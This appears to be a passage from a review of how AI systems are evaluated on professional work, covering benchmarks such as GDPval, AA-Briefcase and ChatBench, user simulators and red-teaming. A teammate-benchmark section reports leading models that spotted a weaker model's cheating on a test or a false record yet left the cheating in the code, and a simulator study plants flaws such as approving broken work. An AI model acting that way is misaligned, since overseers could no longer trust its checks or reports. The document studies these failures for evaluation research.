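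| Substandard outputs caught (d) | Time per task | Time saved | Finished work that is substandard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 minutes | 11% | 0% |
| 80% | 311 minutes | 23% | 12% |
| 50% | 237 minutes | 41% | 31% |
| 0% | 114 minutes | 72% | 61% |

The model seems to save more time when the reviewer catches fewer of its mistakes, so a firm that recorded only hours would count careless reviewing as an improvement.

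The experts' 71% agreement gives a rough idea of how high *d* might be. If two graders each pick the better of two deliverables, and each is right with probability *q* independently of the other, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. A reviewer who missed 18% of the substandard outputs would let one through in about 11% of tasks (0.61 × 0.18). The calculation is only illustrative, because some disagreements are about taste, and graders who miss the same errors would agree more often than equally accurate graders who err independently.

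The graders also had an advantage over a reviewer at work, because they could compare deliverables for the same task. A missing section is easier to notice when another document includes it. The 109 minutes come from these comparisons, so they may be a poor estimate of how long it takes to check one document alone.

Other features of the estimate make GPT-5 look less useful than it might be. An output counts as substandard unless experts rated it better than the professional's, and the formula then adds the time needed to redo the whole task. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, about 48% of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar" and 23% preferred GPT-5's version. Only about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic" (3% were "catastrophic"). At most about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were therefore unfit to use (0.61 × 0.29). An expert who caught and redid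 only those would need about 186 minutes per task, a saving of 54%, so the saving depends heavily on the standard the reviewer applies. But the researchers acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

The researchers calculated the time saving from separate measurements and did not time experts as they reviewed and repaired GPT-5's work. METR's software trial is a reason for caution, because its estimates of repair time alone implied a saving, but the developers took longer with AI.

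### Tests that make the system find its own context

In several newer benchmarks, the AI system has to search a simulated workplace for the information it needs. One is APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that connects professionals with AI laboratories. *ShellBench* (2026) describes it as 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, each with a large collection of files and graded by a language model against a rubric. Professionals created the files by working on mock projects for days, and would need an hour or two for a typical task. In August 2026, *StagedWorkspace* (2026) reported that a system using GPT-5.4 passed 37.7% of tasks on a single attempt. The published figure for the same model running in different software was 1.7 points lower.

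APEX-Agents also measures how often a system passes a task in all eight attempts. A system with an independent 37.7% chance of passing each attempt would do this on about one task in 2,500, while a system that always passed the same 37.7% of tasks and always failed the rest would do it on 37.7%. People could learn which tasks the second system fails and plan around them, which is hardly possible when failures are random.

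Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 tasks in four projects that would each take weeks. Together, the projects have nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. The tasks are private, but a public example on due diligence, the research an investor does before a deal, includes a market overview among its deliverables. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), a rubric lists pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the deliverable meets requirements hidden in the files, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions. Graders also compare the deliverable with another model's version, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.

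In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score but passed every check on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. As of 6 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1813, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1800, a difference within the margin of error. Elo ratings rank systems against one another, so they don't show what share of tasks a system completed.

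GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, covers eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. In one finance task, a private equity fund is buying a majority stake in a snack company for $880 million, and the AI system must find the facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. Systems normally have eight hours for a task. Each system's score is its average pass rate over three attempts, with each field counting equally. Under30CEO reports that the best overall score was 12% and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Because tasks are scored pass or fail, these zeros don't show how close any system came to passing.

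The benchmark that Berkeley researchers publicised in July 2026 appears to be *Agents' Last Exam*. More than 250 industry experts helped write its 1,000-plus tasks, which have outcomes that software can verify. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, AI agents completed about one task in four. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports an average full pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier. The two figures are compatible if the first covers all the tasks.

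In the Remote Labor Index, experts assess complete pieces of remote work. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for work, lists professional acceptance as a main criterion of the index and an "automation rate" as its score. Judging whether work is acceptable is close to the decision a client makes, and it lets experts reject work for reasons that nobody thought to put in a rubric.

### How one system can score 88% and 3%

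Claude Fable 5 was also tested on BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions based on 238 business school cases (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*). Each question comes with the full text of the case, and another language model grades the answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% with partial credit. The same answers scored 50.9% when each had to satisfy every criterion to get credit.

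The scoring rule alone therefore accounts for a difference of 37 points. If a system meets each of *k* criteria independently with probability *c*, it meets all of them with probability cᵏ. The questions average 13.6 criteria, so with *c* at 0.88 only about 18% of answers would be complete. The actual share was much higher because the omissions were concentrated in certain questions.

Having to find the context also lowers scores. In AA-Briefcase, the most capable models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Even 55% is far below 88%, so the tasks or the criteria must also be harder. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on Surge's benchmark GDP.pdf, made from professional documents, and 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A system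 can evidently do badly on professional work even when it has the right document.

Mercor's two benchmarks differ in several of these ways. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) explains that each prompt in APEX, the older benchmark, comes with its source documents. The top APEX score in Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* is 81.1%, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, more than twice the 37.7% on APEX-Agents. The whole gap cannot be attributed to context, because the two figures come from different models and APEX-Agents counts only tasks that the system passes.

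Familiarity with the test may also matter. Mercor has written additional GDPval tasks that it keeps private, and models do much worse on them.

| | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five models on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. Developers may have trained the other models on the public tasks or similar material. The private tasks may also be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why the order changed.

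Some benchmarks now penalize invented material more than omissions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a deliverable in Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, can meet every criterion and still score zero if it contains a serious hallucination. BusinessCaseBench has no such rule, so a false claim outside its checklist doesn't lower the score. A lawyer choosing a tool would learn more from scores under the legal benchmark's rule than from scores based on partial credit.

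### Errors that are harder to see

Weaker models most often failed AA-Briefcase tasks in obvious ways, by missing relevant files or by submitting unusable work or nothing. Stronger models more often left some requirements unmet, including ones hidden across several files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes this as failing "more quietly". That description fits the unmet requirements but overstates the change, because Artificial Analysis found that unfinished analysis and formatting errors were still common among the strongest models. The figures also show only the mix of failures within each group of models, so stronger models could be making fewer errors of every kind, with the obvious ones falling fastest.

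*Era by Eon* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the omissions. Its researchers asked twelve AI agents questions about a company's records. In one question, two amounts conflicted, but a note on the customer's record stated which system to trust. Claude Fable 5.1 found the note in every run. Two other questions had no such note. In one, the agent had to notice that only one of several proposals had a price guarantee covering the signing date. The agents gave one correct answer in 72 runs of these two questions. The four strongest agents made fewer searches and other tool calls on them than on any other question, and never declined to answer. The researchers suggest that an agent reads the record named in the question, finds a plausible value and stops. The test had only eight questions, so it can't show how common this is in ordinary work.

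BusinessCaseBench shows a related change over two years of OpenAI models. The share of incomplete answers fell from 86.8% with GPT-4 Turbo to 52.4% with GPT-5.4, while the average share of criteria that answers missed fell from 36.1% to 12.8%. Complete answers miss nothing, so dividing the second figure by the first gives the size of the gap in an average incomplete answer:

36.1 / 86.8 ≈ 0.42 and 12.8 / 52.4 ≈ 0.24

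Incomplete answers from GPT-4 Turbo lacked about 42% of what the instructor expected, and those from GPT-5.4 lacked about 24%. Patel and colleagues describe these as strong drafts that omit important considerations, fail to reconcile competing constraints or don't give a full recommendation. Instructors might still give many of them good marks, because a checklist can be too strict for an open question. Three human graders checked only ten answers together, and their scores correlated moderately with the automatic ones (0.54).

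Developers can also remove visible faults easily. In GDPval, black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. A longer prompt that told the model to inspect its own pages eliminated them, and experts then preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. Better formatting is useful, but it also removes a sign that might have led a reviewer to look more closely.

It is reasonable to infer that reviewers will catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of failures with a visible fault and 40% of those caused only by a hidden omission. If *v* is the share of failures with a visible fault,

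w = 0.9v + 0.4(1 − v)

Suppose a weaker model fails 60 tasks in 100, half of them visibly. The reviewer catches 65% of these failures (*w* = 0.65), and 21 get through. A stronger model fails 30 tasks, a fifth of them visibly. *w* drops to 0.50, but only 15 failures get through, so the team still does better. However, if the reviewer also comes to trust the stronger model and catches only 20% of its hidden omissions, about 20 failures get through, almost as many as with the weaker model.

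These numbers are invented, and direct evidence is scarce. The benchmarks don't record whether a reviewer noticed the omissions. The BCG brand case is the closest experiment, because GPT-4's mistake there also came from a hidden omission. But all the consultants with AI had GPT-4 and saw the same kind of error, so the experiment can't show whether hidden omissions are harder to catch than visible faults. No published trial appears to have made that comparison using deliverables from weaker and stronger models.

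A second model might help with the checking. Patel and colleagues tested three leading models, and only 6.2% of the criteria went unmet by all three. A reviewer who compared drafts from different models might therefore spot something that one of them left out. But they would also have more to read and still have to decide which of the extra points mattered.

### Which jobs the tests cover

In October 2026, Mercor published a map of how 29 benchmarks cover 923 US occupations. Only 208 occupations (23%) had at least one task covered by five or more test items. An occupation counted even if its other tasks had no items, so the figure overstates how thoroughly benchmarks test those 208 jobs. Five items are also very few, since a system that fails 45% of similar tasks would still pass all five about one time in 20.

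Some of the uncovered occupations are manual jobs, which a test of computer work can't cover. A benchmark might still cover the paperwork that a nurse or an electrician does with AI, but no other part of the job.

Mercor has a commercial interest in these results. By its own account, it supplies experts to AI laboratories, runs the APEX benchmarks and helps large companies deploy AI. Expert-written tasks and rubrics can train models as well as test them, so the company could sell them to fill every gap on the map. Low scores on its private tasks also suggest that developers need more data. Surge AI is in the same position, and specialist partners supplied the tasks for GDPx. OpenAI, by contrast, sells models and gains if GDPval shows them approaching professional quality, although it published results in which a competitor's model came first.

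These interests don't make the results wrong. Keeping a benchmark's tasks private keeps the answers out of models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. OpenAI found faults in two software benchmarks partly because it could read the tasks.

### Comparison with people's results

No published study appears to have compared scores on any of these benchmarks with the results of professionals using the same systems. Among the benchmarks in *Work Agents*, CentaurBench comes closest. It scores a model on its own deliverables and on how well it guides a weaker model. The weaker model takes the place of a human worker, so the score doesn't show whether a person would follow the guidance or notice a mistake in it.

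Merali's second experiment is closer to what is needed. It found that people using stronger models did not get better grades, but its tasks were short. Nobody has run a similar comparison on the day-long tasks in GDPval or the multi-file projects in AA-Briefcase.

GDPval already has most of what such a study would need: the tasks, the professionals' deliverables, estimates of how long each task takes, and experts who can grade the work. The researchers would have to recruit more professionals, randomly assign them different models or no model, and have the experts grade their work. The measured times and error rates would replace the assumptions about the reviewer in OpenAI's formula. If the study included enough models, the results would also show whether a higher GDPval score leads to better finished work.

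## Tests that put a person beside the AI

*ChatBench* compared AI-alone scores with team results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark much simpler than GDPval. Chang and colleagues gave the same 396 questions to people alone, to two AI models alone, and to people using one of the models. Such tests take time and money, so other researchers have used a language model to simulate the person, with mixed success.

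### What ChatBench compared

The questions covered five MMLU subjects, three of them in mathematics. The two models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. The researchers recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot. About half, chosen at random, had to attempt each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, while the rest went straight to the chatbot. Participants earned $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The dataset, including two pilot studies, has 7,336 conversations.

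Chang and colleagues also asked each model every question 50 times with each of several methods. In the letter-only tests, which follow common benchmark practice, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text test, the model received the question and the options and could reply in any form. GPT-4o extracted the answer.

| | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
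|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78–81% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 41–45% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 28–40% | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 46–55% | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73–79% | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

(The AI-alone scores come from the free-text test, and the results with AI come from people who went straight to the chatbot. The ranges for people alone cover the participants assigned to each model.)

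People scored higher with GPT-4o than without it in every subject, though the improvement in moral scenarios could be due to chance. In the other four subjects, people using GPT-4o still scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. People using Llama scored between 7 points below and 5 points above whichever did better alone, the person or Llama.

Averaged over the five subjects, the gap between the two models was 25 percentage points when they answered alone and 9 points when people used them. It was 5 points among people who had first attempted the question themselves. Users got many questions wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly, and they corrected more of Llama's mistakes. Chang and colleagues point out that a firm might reasonably choose a small model that runs on the user's device if people do nearly as well with it as with a large one.

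The participants who attempted each question twice show how often the chatbot changed a person's answer. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. If *h* is a person's accuracy alone, the expected change is

0.54(1 − h) − 0.10h

which is positive as long as *h* is below about 84%. At the same rates, someone who was right 95% of the time alone would do worse with the chatbot. A real expert would probably spoil fewer than 10% of their correct answers, so 84% is only a rough guide to where help turns into harm.

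### A question about marbles

In one of the questions, a bag holds 4 red and 6 blue marbles. Someone takes out a marble, does not put it back, and takes out another. The participant has to find the probability that both are the same colour. The chance of two reds is 4/10 × 3/9 and the chance of two blues is 6/10 × 5/9, so the answer is

12/90 + 30/90 = 7/15 ≈ 0.47

Suppose that a participant asks the chatbot for the chance of getting the same colour twice from a bag with 4 red and 6 blue marbles, and forgets to mention that the first marble stays out. (This conversation is invented.) The model might assume that the marble goes back into the bag, and calculate

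(4/10)² + (6/10)² = 0.52

The model's arithmetic is correct for the incomplete question it received, but its answer, 0.52, is not among the options, which are 1/8, 8/15, 1/15 and 7/15. A participant who picks the closest option, 8/15 (about 0.53), will be wrong. Another might wonder why 0.52 is missing, reread the question and notice the omitted detail. Neither outcome occurs when the AI is tested alone, because the model always receives the whole question.

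Judging by the records, losses of this kind seem to have been common. In conversations where the participant got a question wrong that the model alone had always answered correctly, the participant's first message was not a near-copy of the original question in 69% of cases with GPT-4o and 58% with Llama.

Conversation could also improve the model's answer. On some questions a model was right less than 10% of the time alone, yet a participant using it answered correctly. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 49% of these conversations and Llama in 43%. In about 10% of them, the model began with a wrong answer or none and reached the right one as the participant went on. In the rest, the participant got there without a correct answer from the AI. (GPT-4o classified all the conversations, so some of these percentages may be slightly off.)

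ChatBench disabled copying and pasting of the question, which must have increased paraphrasing. The researchers reasoned that people with a question of their own have no text to paste. That is true of a patient describing symptoms, but a lawyer can paste in a whole contract. ChatBench may therefore overstate how much information gets lost in jobs where the important facts are already in a document.

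### Whether AI-alone accuracy "fails to predict" team accuracy

Chang and colleagues conclude that AI-alone accuracy "fails to predict" the accuracy of people using the AI. Their main evidence is that the averages for the AI alone and for people using it differ in several subjects by more than chance would explain. They also found a correlation of about 0.45 between the two kinds of score across individual questions, using free-text scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

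Chance lowers this figure, because only a handful of people answered each question with each model. To estimate by how much, the researchers assumed that people using the AI were as likely as the AI alone to get each question right. They simulated as many answers per question as they had collected, and repeated this 100 times. The simulated correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. The real figure was far lower, so the two scores measure different things.

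But a correlation of 0.45 means that AI-alone accuracy accounts for only about a fifth (0.45 squared) of the differences between questions in how well people did. When the researchers combined it with the accuracy of people alone, the correlation rose to 0.63 for participants who went straight to the chatbot (about 40% of the differences) and 0.55 for those who tried the question first (about 30%). AI-alone accuracy was less predictive of how much people improved with the AI, with a correlation of about 0.26. This is partly due to noise, since an improvement is the difference between two rough estimates.

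The average error fell from 21 percentage points to 10 when the model could reply in free text instead of a single letter, so more than half of the original error came from testing the model unrealistically rather than from how people use it. The single-letter scores were mostly too low. On elementary mathematics, Llama scored 43% with single-letter replies and 88% with free text, probably because it could then work through the calculation. People using it scored 86%.

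Both kinds of AI-alone test also ranked the models correctly. GPT-4o scored higher than Llama in every subject, and its users did better than Llama's in every subject except elementary mathematics, where those who had tried the questions first tied. This was an easy test because the two models differ greatly in ability. Still, the AI-alone scores showed which model was more useful and roughly how well its users would do, so "fails to predict" is too strong. They were, however, a poor guide to which questions those users would get wrong.

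The participants were paid online workers answering exam questions that someone else had chosen, and a wrong answer cost them only 10 cents. A professional would usually know the subject better and have more reason to check, but might also be under more pressure to finish. The finding that the prompt matters probably carries over to other work, but the particular numbers may not.

### Training a language model to play the user

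A user simulator is a language model that plays the person in a test conversation. Chang and colleagues built one from GPT-4o. It received an exam question and wrote an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either wrote another message or submitted an answer. At first it made far fewer mistakes than real people, much like the Oxford study's simulated patients.

To make the simulator more realistic, the researchers fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. A conversation in which the participant sent *k* messages gave *k* + 1 training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer. The simulator then held ten conversations with each model on each of the other 159 questions, and the researchers compared its accuracy with that of real people.

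| Correlation with the accuracy of real people | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter-only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning the simulator raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. However, before fine-tuning, the simulator predicted people's results less well than a free-text test with no simulated person. The fine-tuned simulator's correlation was 14 points higher than the free-text test's for GPT-4o and 4 points higher for Llama, though the Llama difference could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned simulator also reduced the average error per question from 20 percentage points to 15 for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama.

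The 159 questions were not in the simulator's training data, but they came from the same subjects, and the simulator was paired with the same two models as in that data. The test therefore can't show whether the simulator could predict how people will do with a new model, which a developer would want to know.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Newer studies have compared simulators with people on τ-bench (tau-bench), a customer-service benchmark. An AI agent has to handle requests such as changing a flight or returning an order, using the company's database and following its rules. A language model normally plays the customer, and software checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

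In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching as much as 77.8%. The researchers call this an "easy mode".

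The simulated customers tended to be polite, wordy and well organised. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Some simulators supplied names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a real customer might only write that they need help with a return. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong. An agent that succeeds with these simulators has therefore rarely had to get missing information from an impatient customer.

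At least one simulator, GPT-4o, distorted the agent's success rate only a little. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, compared the agent's success rate with each simulator to its success rate with people. For GPT-4o, the average difference was 9.6 percentage points. The average difference between separate groups of people was 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o matched people nearly as well as one group of people matched another. A simulator can evidently give a reasonable estimate of how often the agent succeeds even if it writes very unlike a customer.

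People's judgments of success also differed from the software's. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. Some of this difference reflects known faults in the benchmark, which may not accept every valid solution. But customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied even though the agent has changed the wrong order.

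In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap that would look important between two agents on a leaderboard. The researchers also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of success with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, only about five points lower.

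The differences at particular levels were larger. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0%. The difference on the hardest tasks is partly an artefact of running each task only five times. If the agent's true success rate on a task were 20%, it would fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the tasks at the 0% level were ones it could sometimes complete. This doesn't explain the drop on the tasks at 60%.

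Averages over all users can also hide which people the agent serves badly. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a company that relied on them could miss the agent's lower success rate with this group.

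Some evidence is more favourable to simulators. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier project, SimulatorArena, whose simulators ranked AI assistants much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document writing. Like a capability benchmark, a simulator may be better at ranking systems than at predicting the results people will get with them.

### Simulators that accept broken work

Simulated users would be most misleading if they approved bad work, since a test could then show a success where a careful person would have found an error. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing quality tests for simulators could detect such problems by deliberately introducing flaws into simulated users in ten ways. For example, they told some to approve broken or incomplete work, changed the goals of others, and made some favour a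 particular AI agent.

Three existing sets of quality tests detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones. The researchers' proposed set detected all ten, but they developed it after studying these faults, so it may do less well on faults that nobody planned.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) separately measures whether a simulated user follows its instructions, and reports that the agent's score barely reflects the most common failure. Even a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may not behave like a person. Designers can instruct it to check the agent's work, but the instructions can't provide a reliable estimate of how often a tired accountant would check it.

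### Forecasting what professionals keep

To stand in for a professional, a simulator would have to predict when that person would use the AI's work, correct it or discard it. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do this. The researchers recorded 115 hours of work by 50 professionals in 40 occupations, including an architect and a music producer. The professionals worked on problems from their own jobs, mainly with Anthropic's Claude, though they could also use other AI tools.

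The recordings cover work outside the chat window, where much of the checking happens. In one, Claude produced a floor plan and the architect rebuilt it in design software, keeping the zoning but correcting the lobby and storage areas. A chat log would have included Claude's plan but not the architect's changes.

Two people labelled 692 responses by professionals to the AI's work. The professionals used the work unchanged in 65.9% of cases, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. Legal workers modified 41% of what they received, about twice as much as people in any other sector. The researchers then showed AI models the recording up until the work arrived and asked them what the professional would do next.

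A plain percentage of correct forecasts would be misleading here, because a model that always forecast "adopt" would be right 65.9% of the time. The researchers used F1 instead. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the model's forecasts of that label that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the real cases that it found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Always predicting "adopt" gives a precision of 0.659 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 is 0.794. The F1 for "modify" and "reject" is zero, so the average F1 over the three labels is 0.794 / 3, or 26.5%.

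| | F1, forecasting the response | F1, after seeing the response |
|---|---|---|
| Always "adopt" | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.3% | 71.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's figures come from about half of the cases or fewer, because testing it was expensive, so its small lead over Claude may not reflect a real difference. All three models did better than always guessing "adopt". They were worst at predicting rejections, where even Claude's F1 was only 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted "adopt" for 71% of the work that professionals rejected. Showing the models more of the earlier recording did not consistently improve their predictions.

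The last column suggests that some of the difficulty lies in following the recording, because the models often mislabelled what the professional did even when they could see it. The researchers compared the models with simple guessing rules and not with other people, so it is hard to say how much better a colleague of the professional would have done.

The models were no better at judging how the work had gone. The professionals rated each step from 1 to 5 and mostly gave high ratings. Always guessing the most common rating produced a smaller average error than any of the models did.

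Even a perfect forecaster of these labels would not predict failures, because the label is "adopt" whenever a professional uses the AI's work unchanged, whether the work was correct or the professional missed a mistake in it. To estimate *r* and *w*, the researchers would also need an expert to check whether each piece of AI work was correct.

### AI agents as teammates

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested the AI's side of teamwork. Their benchmark has 240 tasks built from accident reports, clinical cases, negotiations and other sources. It covers eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, refusing unsafe shortcuts and checking work left by another model.

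The teammates are simulated. In every task, one follows a script of fixed lines and causes a problem, for instance by withholding a fact or pressing for a bad decision. Any other teammates are language models. Separate models judge the tested AI's replies, and those judgments determine the next scripted line. Software checks the final result.

Each AI does every task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team with the difficult teammate. Its score counts only the tasks it solved alone. A low score therefore can't simply mean that the task was too hard, a possibility that most comparisons between AI-alone scores and team results don't rule out.

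Google's Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100. The leading models refused nearly all unsafe requests, but they often gave way in arguments. In one negotiation over camping supplies, Claude Opus 5.5 found the split with the highest combined value for the two sides, 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to leave. The leading models reached the best possible deal in only 14% of such conflicts, but their deals were worth 95% of the best total on average.

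The results on inherited work matter more to anyone planning to have one AI check another. In these tasks, a weaker model had cheated on a test or written a false record before the tested model took over. The leading models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same work themselves. They often pointed out the cheating but left it in the code.

The researchers compared the models with published results for people in six similar tasks, because people given the benchmark itself would know that it was a test. In three of these tasks, every model that could solve the task alone succeeded every time, which was better than the people had done. In another, all the leading models worked out who had caused a car crash by combining clues from their teammates, compared with 93% of human groups. But when a teammate became upset and went quiet, models found the right driver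 in only 20% of runs.

For 13 of the negotiations, only one of the original human pairs had reached the best joint deal, while the leading models reached it in 24% of runs. The comparison is unfair because the people were bargaining for their own points and the models were trying to maximise the total. The settings and incentives differed in the other comparisons too. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether a high-scoring model is a better partner for a person. The benchmark can show that an AI fails to ask a quiet colleague for a missing fact, but a human colleague might notice the gap and speak up.

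### Cost, delay and repeatability

Tests with people need not be expensive when the tasks are short. Chang and colleagues paid the participants in their main study at most $6.30 each, or about $4,100 in total before the website's fees. Long professional tasks are another matter. If a professional earned the $150 an hour that METR paid its programmers, the 220 public GDPval tasks would cost

220 × 404/60 × $150 ≈ $220,000

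for one attempt at each, before any grading. A comparison of several models would cost that much for every model, and again for a group without AI, though people might finish sooner with AI.

Small differences between models make the problem worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two teams with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, a test needs about

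n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each team. If the teams are right 75% and 70% of the time, *n* is about 1,250. If they are right 75% and 73% of the time, it is about 7,500. Several answers from the same person count for less than the same number from different people, so the real requirement is higher. An automatic test can collect that many answers from a model in a short time, but recruiting the people may take longer than the model remains current.

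Recordings can reduce the delay, because Hayati and colleagues can show their videos to each new model without asking the professionals to work again. However, the professionals in the videos can't react to the new model, so the videos can test whether a model forecasts what people did, but not how well people would do with a better AI partner.

People also change as they learn how to use AI, remember questions they have seen and come to expect more from the tools, so an experiment repeated a year later may give a different result even with the same model. Testing a group without AI at the same time helps separate changes in people from changes in the AI. Repeating an experiment over a shorter period seems less of a problem. In the τ-bench study, three separate groups of people did the same 165 tasks and behaved much more like one another than like any of the simulators.

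### Proposals to test with people routinely

In 2025 Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. According to *UpBench* (2025), they argue that such tests would measure how much an AI helps people, while ordinary benchmarks measure only how well it can replace them. *CentaurEval* (2025) applies the idea to programming by comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI.

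In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues argue that current tests systematically miss harms that build up as someone keeps using an AI system. They set out principles for tests that follow the interaction between person and system. They compare AI with medicines and cars, whose makers study the effects on people before and after release. A 25-minute experiment like ChatBench couldn't show whether someone checks an AI's answers less carefully after six months of good ones.

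*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes the practical difficulties as real but no greater than others that AI researchers have overcome. That is plausible for short tasks, given what ChatBench cost. For day-long professional tasks, testing each new model would cost much more, and developers have little reason to pay for it while customers and regulators accept scores from tests of the AI alone.

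Zhou and colleagues, who ran the τ-bench study with 451 people, recommend that developers first compare AI systems broadly with simulated users. People would then do a smaller set of tasks that covers each field and includes easy and hard cases, and developers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. The US standards agency NIST has included field tests with people in its work on AI safety.

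A small test with people can't distinguish two nearly equal models, but it could estimate how often people catch the AI's errors. Measuring *w* to within about 5 percentage points takes about 400 cases in which the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people would have to do about 4,000 ordinary tasks to encounter that many. Testers could save most of that effort by running the AI alone first, then giving people mainly the tasks it got wrong, mixed with enough it got right that people don't learn to expect an error. The errors would be ones the AI really makes, unlike those that researchers planted in medical advice.

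## Red-teaming and other safety tests before release

Before releasing an AI model, developers test both what it can do and whether it could cause harm. People often take part in the safety tests, but they are usually trying to make the model misbehave rather than to get work done with it. A developer can therefore collect thousands of harmful outputs without learning how often users would accept the model's mistakes in everyday work.

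### How red-teaming works

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately searching for harmful or faulty behaviour. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, including ones at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what should happen afterwards.

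The organisers choose which version of the model to test and which harms to look for. A few exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but most had a broad one, such as any "harmful" behaviour. Organisers hope broad instructions will lead testers to explore many risks, but some testers with little time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce.

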